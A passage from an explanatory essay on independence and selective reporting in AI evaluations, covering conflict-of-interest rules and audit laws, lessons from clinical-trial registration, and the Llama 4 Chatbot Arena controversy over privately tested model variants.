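- **Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator must state whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.
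- **Personal shares.** Anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or has an immediate family member who does, should stay out of the evaluation.

Control by the developer therefore disqualifies an evaluator, and personally owning shares disqualifies an individual. The evaluator only has to disclose the other conflicts on this list to readers.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in two blog posts. In the first, on 28 November 2026, he argued that its members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and the movement of staff. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. He reviewed it in the second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on 3 December and concluded that it was full of loopholes.

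His clearest objection is to the word "simultaneously" in the employment rule. An evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can one who has just finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of evaluators with ties to the company they evaluated. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI consultant, whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his former job.

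He also points out that section 2.2 applies only to the developer under test. A competitor could control the evaluator's finances without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still owns the shares. Two US heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

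These examples show connections, but none shows that a connection changed a result. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. But the employment rule does have a gap, which would be easy to close by asking about jobs held in the past few years and any current job talks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, including METR staff, went further and recommended cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and its auditors.

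A cooling-off period would keep some well-qualified people out of the work. This helps explain why standards rely so heavily on disclosure, which doesn't exclude them but does require readers to know what to do with the information.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got written advice from another participant who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. In one version, the estimators knew that their adviser gained from a high estimate.

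Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added. As a result, estimators earned less and advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed.

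The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the estimator had fair warning, or may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount their advice.

The experiment does not show that AEF-1 makes evaluations worse, because an AI evaluator is in a different position from the advisers in the experiment. The advisers could inflate a number without harming their reputations, and they presumably knew they were doing it. An AI evaluator signs its reports, and other people may later test the same model and contradict it.

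Readers can do little with a disclosed conflict of interest. Suppose evaluators report that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, and disclose that one of the five testers was negotiating a job with the developer. Readers can't work out from this how much less to believe the result, and few can repeat the test. The evaluators may not know either, since the agents in the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues greatly underestimated their own bias.

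Disclosure is more useful before the work starts, when whoever commissions the evaluation can still replace the person or have someone else repeat the test. It is also more useful when it has a fixed consequence, such as losing a vote. A standard that requires disclosure only in the finished report has neither advantage.

### What the new laws require

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement now in law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the act. Under the act, audits start in 2028 for companies that train the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company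 has followed the act's safety and reporting rules, which doesn't necessarily involve testing a model.

The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the findings. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who carried it out.

The ban on payment by results prevents the most blatant abuse, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again the next year, and the audit clause does not stop the developer from dismissing a strict one. The act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers free computing credits or a donor's shares in the developer.

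According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of California's SB 813 would have helped developers in court if a private body had certified their models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed that provision. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reported that the bill had failed, but the governor signed a narrower version on 9 September 2026.

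The final text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate private bodies as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) to audit AI developers. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, with help from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as they don't depend on the result, and must report changes in its funding each year. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime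 before national and international standards were ready.

Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). If an IVO verifies a company's system, the company can use that as evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the IVO most likely to approve their system.

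The most detailed proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two kinds of audit. Large developers would have to hire an auditor to check their compliance every year, under almost the same rules as in Illinois. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate and report at least every six months.

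Several provisions would make an IVO less dependent on the company that hires it:

- An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from.
- The IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it.
- The department can order a further assessment to reproduce or validate findings. This resembles a back-check, though the bill does not say that a different IVO must do it.
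- An IVO can lose its licence if models that it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

The developer still selects the IVO, and the bill places no limit on dismissing it. Much would depend on regulations that nobody has written. The official who would write them would run an office that the bill creates only through one line in its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026.

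### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of private auditing argue that the people who understand the newest models best work for developers or for a few specialist organisations, and that a civil servant who assigns auditors may not know which of them can test for a particular danger. A team that is good at biosecurity may be poor at computer security. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois act describes a profession that does not exist. If only three organisations can do the work, assigning one of them may not change much.

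A developer may also need results within weeks, before it releases a model. An evaluator who already knows the company's systems can start at once, while a newly assigned one has to learn them first. Developers also have secrets to protect, including unreleased models and details of their security, and are likely to show more to an organisation they trust. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with their financial auditors and the security testers they hire.

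Supporters also expect competition and licensing to keep the auditors honest. Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, favours the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing organisations, let them improve their methods, and allow the government to revoke a licence if the work is inadequate. The Foundation for American Innovation expects each IVO to build a track record, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

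But that list leaves out strictness. A developer may avoid strict auditors as well as slow ones, because both can delay a release. Competition on price is also risky, as the cheap audits in Gujarat showed. AI Frontiers also objects to auditors' incentive to be lenient, which Kalkar and colleagues compare to the incentive in issuer-pays credit ratings.

The threat of losing its licence answers part of this objection, because it gives an IVO a reason not to be lenient. The threat is stronger the more often the government can tell that an IVO was wrong. AI catastrophes are expected to be very rare, so a lenient IVO could keep a clean record for years, as the credit raters did with mortgage securities. To find mistakes sooner, the government would have to repeat some of the IVO's work or pay someone else to do it.

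The need for expertise and secrecy is a reason to use private specialists and to let a developer object to one who can't keep its information safe, but the developer doesn't have to make the final choice. A regulator could vet a list of organisations for skill and security, let the developer strike off any with a documented problem, and choose from the rest. The need for speed is a stronger objection to having a regulator assign evaluators, unless each assignment lasts several years, so that the evaluator is already in place when a new model is ready.

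### Who selects, who pays and who can dismiss

The designs on offer divide these powers differently. The entries for insurance are partly inference, because proposals differ on the details.

| Design | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an auditor (Illinois) | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer hires a licensed IVO (FRONTIER Act) | Developer, from a licensed group | Developer | Developer; the government can revoke the licence |
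| Developer pays but does not select | Regulator | Developer | Regulator |
| Pooled industry fund | Fund administrator | Developers, through fees | Fund administrator |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, through premiums | Insurer; the developer can change insurer |
| Government tester | Government | Taxpayers | Government |

British financial regulation already has a version of the third design. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a bank or other firm and appoint the reviewer, while the firm pays. The regulator can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, so choosing and paying are separate only when the regulator makes the appointment itself.

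Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund, which comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay fees in advance to a separately governed administrator, which would select, assign and pay the IVOs. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use. A separate body would check a random sample of each IVO's work, and IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would probably gain from a guaranteed source of funding.

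Some of their precedents fit better than others. US law makes listed companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but those companies still hire their own auditors. The Health Effects Institute is a closer match. It studies the effects of air pollution with money from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and committees independent of both funders evaluate the projects. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, shows one way to protect evaluators from dismissal. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and separate trustees must agree before a member's contract can end early. The board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

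Tech Policy Press instead proposes a voluntary fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The fund could start without a new law and would keep each evaluator's income from depending on any one developer, but the developers as a group could stop contributing if they disliked the results. The Forum already supports outside assessment "where appropriate". Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes outside assessors as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise that a developer lacks.

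AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a financial reason to assess the risk accurately. This is a positive incentive for accuracy, like Gujarat's bonus, and none of the other designs has one built in. The developer could still shop around for a cheap policy, but the insurer offering it would risk its own money.

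The incentive is weaker for the worst outcomes. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so a disaster big enough to bankrupt it costs it the same whether the damage is $50 billion or $500 billion. It also has few past claims to learn from and no reason to worry about harm that a court wouldn't make the developer pay for. Some insurers may not want the business. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as faulty code or leaked data, which would give insurers a record to learn from.

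Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can hold security clearances that private evaluators may lack. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and limits on salaries can affect public bodies, and AI developers can offer the same specialists far more money. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed also has a stake in the result. Where no law compels a developer to hand over an unreleased model, a government institute needs the developer's permission to test it, as METR does.

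## Fixing the plan and publishing every result: clinical trials

Drug companies still pay for most trials of their own drugs and usually decide who runs them, whereas factories in Gujarat lost the choice of auditor. Medical journals and regulators have tried to take away some of the companies' other choices by making them commit to a plan before the results exist and report the results however they turn out.

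### Why drug companies test their own drugs

Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't approve a new drug without clinical trials showing that it works. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial and an estimate that industry funds 70% of trials. The company that hopes to sell the drug has the strongest reason to pay for its trials. If a public body paid instead, it would spend tax money on drugs that often fail.

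The best trials assign patients to treatments at random, which makes the groups comparable. But the company still decides what to compare its drug with. It can choose a placebo (a dummy pill) or a rival drug that it expects to beat. Oostrom found that companies tend to pick weaker comparison drugs. The company can also give the rival drug at a dose too low to work well, or pick patients whom the rival drug is unlikely to help.

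Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression. Its 2001 report concluded that the herb did not work against major depression. An earlier review with no company sponsor had found that the herb worked better than placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. The Pfizer report criticized earlier trials for using inadequate doses of standard antidepressants. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest supporters didn't expect it to help such patients. The trial and the review could both be correct, because they concern different patients.

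Once the trial is under way, the company can still choose which outcome to emphasise and how to analyse it, for example how to count patients who drop out. It can also decide not to publish.

### The arithmetic of choosing an outcome afterwards

Suppose a drug does nothing, and the researchers measure ten outcomes, such as mood, sleep and anxiety. By convention, they count a result as a success if chance alone would produce one like it no more than 5% of the time. Each outcome therefore has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance of at least one spurious success is the remainder:

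1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

With twenty outcomes, the chance of at least one false success rises to 64%. The true figure is usually lower because real outcomes overlap: a patient who sleeps better will probably also report a better mood. The usual test also counts differences that favour the placebo. If only results that favour the drug count, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a false success, and ten outcomes have a 22% chance of producing at least one. But researchers can also try several definitions and dates for each outcome, which raises the chance again.

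The definition of an outcome can by itself greatly change a trial's result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 when the two groups do equally well, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, so the same patients showed a large difference or almost none, depending on the definition. The reanalysis showed that the original researchers had many definitions to choose from, not that they had chosen a convenient one.

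If the researchers name one outcome beforehand as the test of success, a useless drug has only a 5% chance of passing, however many other things they measure. Running many trials raises the chance of a false success in the same way that testing many outcomes does. If a company runs ten trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of success, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one success, and it can publish that and leave out the failures.

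### Two records of the same antidepressant trials

Companies could keep a failed trial out of the medical journals, but it was much harder to hide one from the FDA. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application. It must file a plan specifying how it will collect and analyse the data, and later report the results those methods give. It also gives FDA statisticians the raw data to check.

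This left two records of the same trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared them in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, using 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files. For each trial, they noted the FDA's verdict on the *primary outcome*, the result specified in the plan as the test of success. Then they looked for a matching journal article and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

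| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as a success | Published as not a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) reported as successes. The FDA counted 38 of the 74 trials (51%) as successes. In 11 trials, the primary outcome had failed, but the article presented another result as the main one and reported a success. Nine of those articles left out the failed outcome.

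The published articles also overstated the drugs' average benefit over placebo by about a third. They put it at 0.41 standard deviations, while the FDA's files showed a smaller but still positive benefit of 0.31.

Differences in drugs, patients or companies cannot explain this gap, because both records describe the same trials. But the comparison does not show who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted the failed trials, or journals may have rejected them.

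### How much the sponsor matters

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) looked at the effect of company money more generally in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

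The usual checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most of them, and better on keeping people unaware of who was getting which treatment. But these checks only cover how researchers carried out a particular trial. They can't detect an unpublished trial of the same drug, and a trial with a weak comparator can pass them all.

Sponsored drugs may also do better in trials because companies choose to fund better drugs. To account for this, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, compared with one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding.

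Across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was compared with the same drugs without its maker's funding. Differences in dose, trial length, or patients' age and severity explained little of this gap, though Oostrom couldn't observe every feature of a trial's design. Selective publication explained much more. She estimated that including unseen trials would shrink the gap by about half or by about 90%, depending on how many she assumed there were. These estimates are rough because they also assume that the unseen trials resemble the unpublished ones she found.

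The effect may be smaller outside psychiatry. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues are comparing commercially funded trials with others that studied a similar question (*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*). Their preliminary estimate, from about a fifth of their data, is that commercial funding makes odds ratios roughly 10% more favourable.

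### From registration to checking the paper

*Registration* means publicly recording a study's plan and main outcome before the results exist. Its simplest use is to show that a trial has begun, so that people can notice if its results are never published. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include leading journals, announced that it would make registration a condition of publication. Trials starting from July 2005 had to be registered by the time they enrolled their first patient. Registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), an update of the antidepressant study.

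A 2007 US law made registration mandatory for many drug and device trials. The law is a little looser than the journals' rule because it allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. It also exempts phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest, and most studies of behavioural treatments.

The registered plan has to define the primary outcome precisely enough that nobody can reinterpret it later. "Improvement in depression" leaves the researchers free to choose the questionnaire, the date, and whether to report an average score or the share of patients who got better, while "average change on the Hamilton depression scale after eight weeks" settles all three choices in advance.

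Even a precisely defined outcome can give different results under different analyses, so researchers also need a dated analysis plan. For example, the FDA judged that two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had failed. A journal article then combined them, handled dropouts by a method other than the primary one, and reported a statistically significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the results using the FDA-reported method, the benefit was no longer significant. The article did report that each trial had failed separately, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

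ClinicalTrials.gov does not require a complete analysis plan at registration, and Decker and Ottaviani say in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (2023) that few entries contain one. They cite a study of economics experiments in which registration alone made no difference to signs of selective reporting, but registration with a complete analysis plan seemed to reduce them.

The 2007 law also sets a deadline for reporting results. For most trials it covers, the deadline is one year after the last patient provides data on the primary outcome. The researchers post a summary in the registry, so they can meet the deadline even if no journal publishes the paper.

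Finally, someone has to compare the published paper with the registered plan. Researchers can edit their registry entry at any time, and the main page shows the latest version. The comparison therefore requires the version from before the trial began, which the registry keeps in its history. Peer reviewers, the experts who assess a paper for a journal, seldom make this comparison. *Discrepancy review* describes a feasibility study of asking them to do so.

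### Did registration make trials more honest?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later.

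Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

But other things changed besides registration. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute became more closely involved in designing and running the trials, and journals adopted stricter reporting standards. Many of the earlier trials also measured blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to change than the deaths and heart attacks that most of the later trials counted. Since every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, the data can't separate the effect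 of registration from the effects of these other changes, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the difference in results.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their researchers may have registered an outcome before seeing the results, but not before setting up the trial. Because public money paid for these trials, they provide little evidence of how a drug company responds to registration.

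Decker and Ottaviani's test depends less on comparing different eras. They examined 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, some registered on time and others only after starting. If nobody is selecting results, they should not pile up just past the 5% threshold for success. The number of primary results jumped at that threshold among trials registered late, but not among those registered on time. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for differences between sponsors, so it isn't just that honest companies register early. But a sponsor may still take more care over some trials than others and register those on time.

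Oostrom's results are consistent with this, as the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after 2005. So is the update by Turner and colleagues, which covers 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials successful, and journals reported all 15 as successes. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Their overstatement of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 standard deviations for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

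The update also lists registry numbers for the trials that have them. Journals accurately reported six of the eight unsuccessful trials with a number, and the other two were the desvenlafaxine trials in the combined article. Journals accurately reported one of the seven without a number and published nothing on the other six. This fits the idea that a trial is hard to hide when the public knows about it. But five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect that drug's history more than registration.

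Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have improved reporting, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Decker and Ottaviani also cite a 2015 study that found no sign that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias. The researchers in Gujarat assigned their new audits at random, but nobody did that with registration. Registration probably helped, but how much of the improvement it caused is unknown.

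### Outcomes still change, and results still go missing

Researchers still often change their outcomes. *Discrepancy review* cites pooled estimates that 29% to 37% of registered studies report a different primary outcome in the paper than in the registry. The estimates draw on more than 6,000 publications, mostly in medicine.

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) checked the registry histories of 292 randomly sampled trials that German university hospitals had completed between 2009 and 2017 (*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*). The primary outcome had changed in 55% of them. In 23% the change was major, meaning that researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. Only 2 of the 161 papers on trials with a change mentioned it. In 41 trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry, so a reader could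 have found the change only by opening the history.

Forbes, Lackey and colleagues reported similar problems in newer trials in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (October 2026). Of 54 trials registered from 2017 onwards, 26 had changed a primary outcome in a way that could affect how people interpret the trial. Nearly all 54 had substantively changed some outcome, and almost all of those recorded the changes after collecting the main data, or even after publication. Three papers disclosed the changes. The sample is small, and many of the changes only made a vague entry more specific.

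Prieto and colleagues cite a study of 389 trials in which those with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects. A changed outcome doesn't prove bias, though, since the pandemic forced some trials to alter their plans. The evidence on who makes such changes is mixed. Holst and colleagues found more registry changes in industry-sponsored trials, while Forbes and colleagues found fewer serious ones. University researchers have a stake too, since a successful trial is easier to publish.

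Many results are also still missing. The FDA announced in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law had posted no results after their deadline. On 30 March it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily, although the law also allows fines. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* cites a finding that only about half of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health posted results on time between 2019 and 2022.

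The FDA could count these missing results only because the trials were registered. Turner's team had needed the agency's internal reviews to find the missing results in their study. For the older drugs, they got paper copies of the reviews from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom of information requests.

### The conditions that made registration work

Registration became common only after medical journals threatened to refuse to publish unregistered trials. The threat mattered to researchers, who need publications for their careers, and to companies, which use journal articles to promote drugs to doctors.

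The FDA has even more leverage, because a company can't sell its drug in the United States without approval. It also receives the plan before the trial starts, so its files contained the failed antidepressant trials that were missing from the journals.

A gatekeeper also has to enforce its rules, but Turner and colleagues note that many journals that claim to follow the registration rule still publish trials registered late or not at all. By the time results are due, the company may already have its approval and the researchers their paper. Neither the FDA's approval decision nor the journal's acceptance then gives them a reason to post missing results.

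Some journals now review a study's plan and provisionally accept the paper before anyone has results, so they can't favour studies that succeed. By 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered this system, called Registered Reports, but few of the major medical journals did.

Some of the other conditions come from how clinical trials work. A trial has a clear starting point, when the first patient enrols, and its main results usually arrive months or years later, so a dated registry entry can show that the plan came first. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov and keeps old versions of each entry, so a company can't quietly replace its original plan. Medical researchers also tend to agree on which outcomes to measure. Oostrom suggests that registries have worked less well in economics partly because economists have fewer such conventions.

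It would also be hard for a company to run a trial privately, see the result, and then register an identical trial as if it were the first. A trial costs $35 million and involves hundreds of patients and their doctors, so an extra one would be expensive and difficult to hide. If a test took an afternoon and cost a few hundred dollars, a registration date would be much weaker evidence that nobody had already seen the result.

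## Selective reporting in AI evaluations

Unlike a clinical trial, an AI benchmark often takes only an afternoon, and the developer can repeat it with different settings. If the developer publishes only its most favorable run, every number it reports is true, but readers may overestimate the model.

### How true scores mislead

A developer can choose which benchmarks to report. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that dozens exist, so a developer can easily leave out the ones on which its model did badly. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, warns that testers also face so many choices at each later stage that any two scores are hard to compare.

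The harness is one of those choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the record of earlier steps while keeping the important parts. If a developer gave its own model this help but tested a rival without it, the comparison would be misleading even though both scores were accurate.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five. With one attempt at each problem, it will score about 20%. If it gets five attempts and only one has to succeed, it will score 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%. The first score is what a customer can expect from asking once, and the second is closer to what a patient user could get out of the model. Someone who sees only "67%" will probably assume the model had one attempt at each problem.

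Developers also decide how to measure rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer reran the rival models under the same conditions as its own in only eight reports. Twenty-two took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Sometimes a developer has to do this because it can't run the other model, but readers then can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the tests.

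Finally, the developer chooses which version of its model to submit. Near the end of development it usually has several candidates, and it can learn a lot by testing them all.

### The best of 27 variants

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model, and a leaderboard measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%.

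On average, the best of 27 such scores is about 2.0 standard deviations above the truth:

expected best score ≈ true score + 2.0 × 10 = true score + 20 points.

The multiplier grows slowly, from about 0.6 for two variants to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty, so the first few variants bring most of the benefit. Collecting more data reduces the excess more than slightly lowering the number of variants. Four times as many votes would halve the error and cut the excess from 20 points to 10.

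Real variants differ in quality, though. If their true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 28 points above the average variant's true level. About 14 of those points would come from finding a better variant, and the other 14 from luck. Fresh votes on the chosen variant would remove the part due to luck.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of its votes against the weaker model, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

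Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. But Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the standard version that people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. That version fell to fifth place when LMArena applied its statistical correction for style. The standard version ranked 32nd.

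LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. The name on the leaderboard did include the word "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

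Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this first-hand.

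### The dispute over private testing

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4. It had also tested 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had tested 10 between January and March, the start-up Reka had tested one, and the researchers found none from academic labs. A company could withdraw variants after seeing their private scores and publish only the best.

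The researchers could not see those private scores, so they estimated the benefit in other ways. They ran a simulation, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures for the gain: about 100 points from ten variants, and about 50 points from twenty. They also submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of them worked, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. These scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

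LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers picked arbitrarily. In LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes added only about 11 points, and the excess disappeared as new users voted. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. The more technical *Feedback on Figure 7* argued that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

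LMArena seems right about the simulation. It also points out that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error. But that margin was roughly 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, as in the example of 27 equal variants. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5, which would give 27 variants an excess of about 10 points. So luck alone could plausibly have added 10 to 20 points to Meta's best score at launch. That would be enough to gain a few places, but it probably can't explain the 30-place gap between two versions of Maverick. Most of that gap is more likely due to customising the model to please voters.

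Private testing also gave companies users' requests, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. When the researchers trained a model partly on such data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because an AI judge scores that benchmark.

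Both sides had a stake. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and its researchers disclose that they began the study after noticing that their model appeared in fewer comparisons than commercial rivals' models did. LMArena was defending its main product.

### What has changed on the leaderboard

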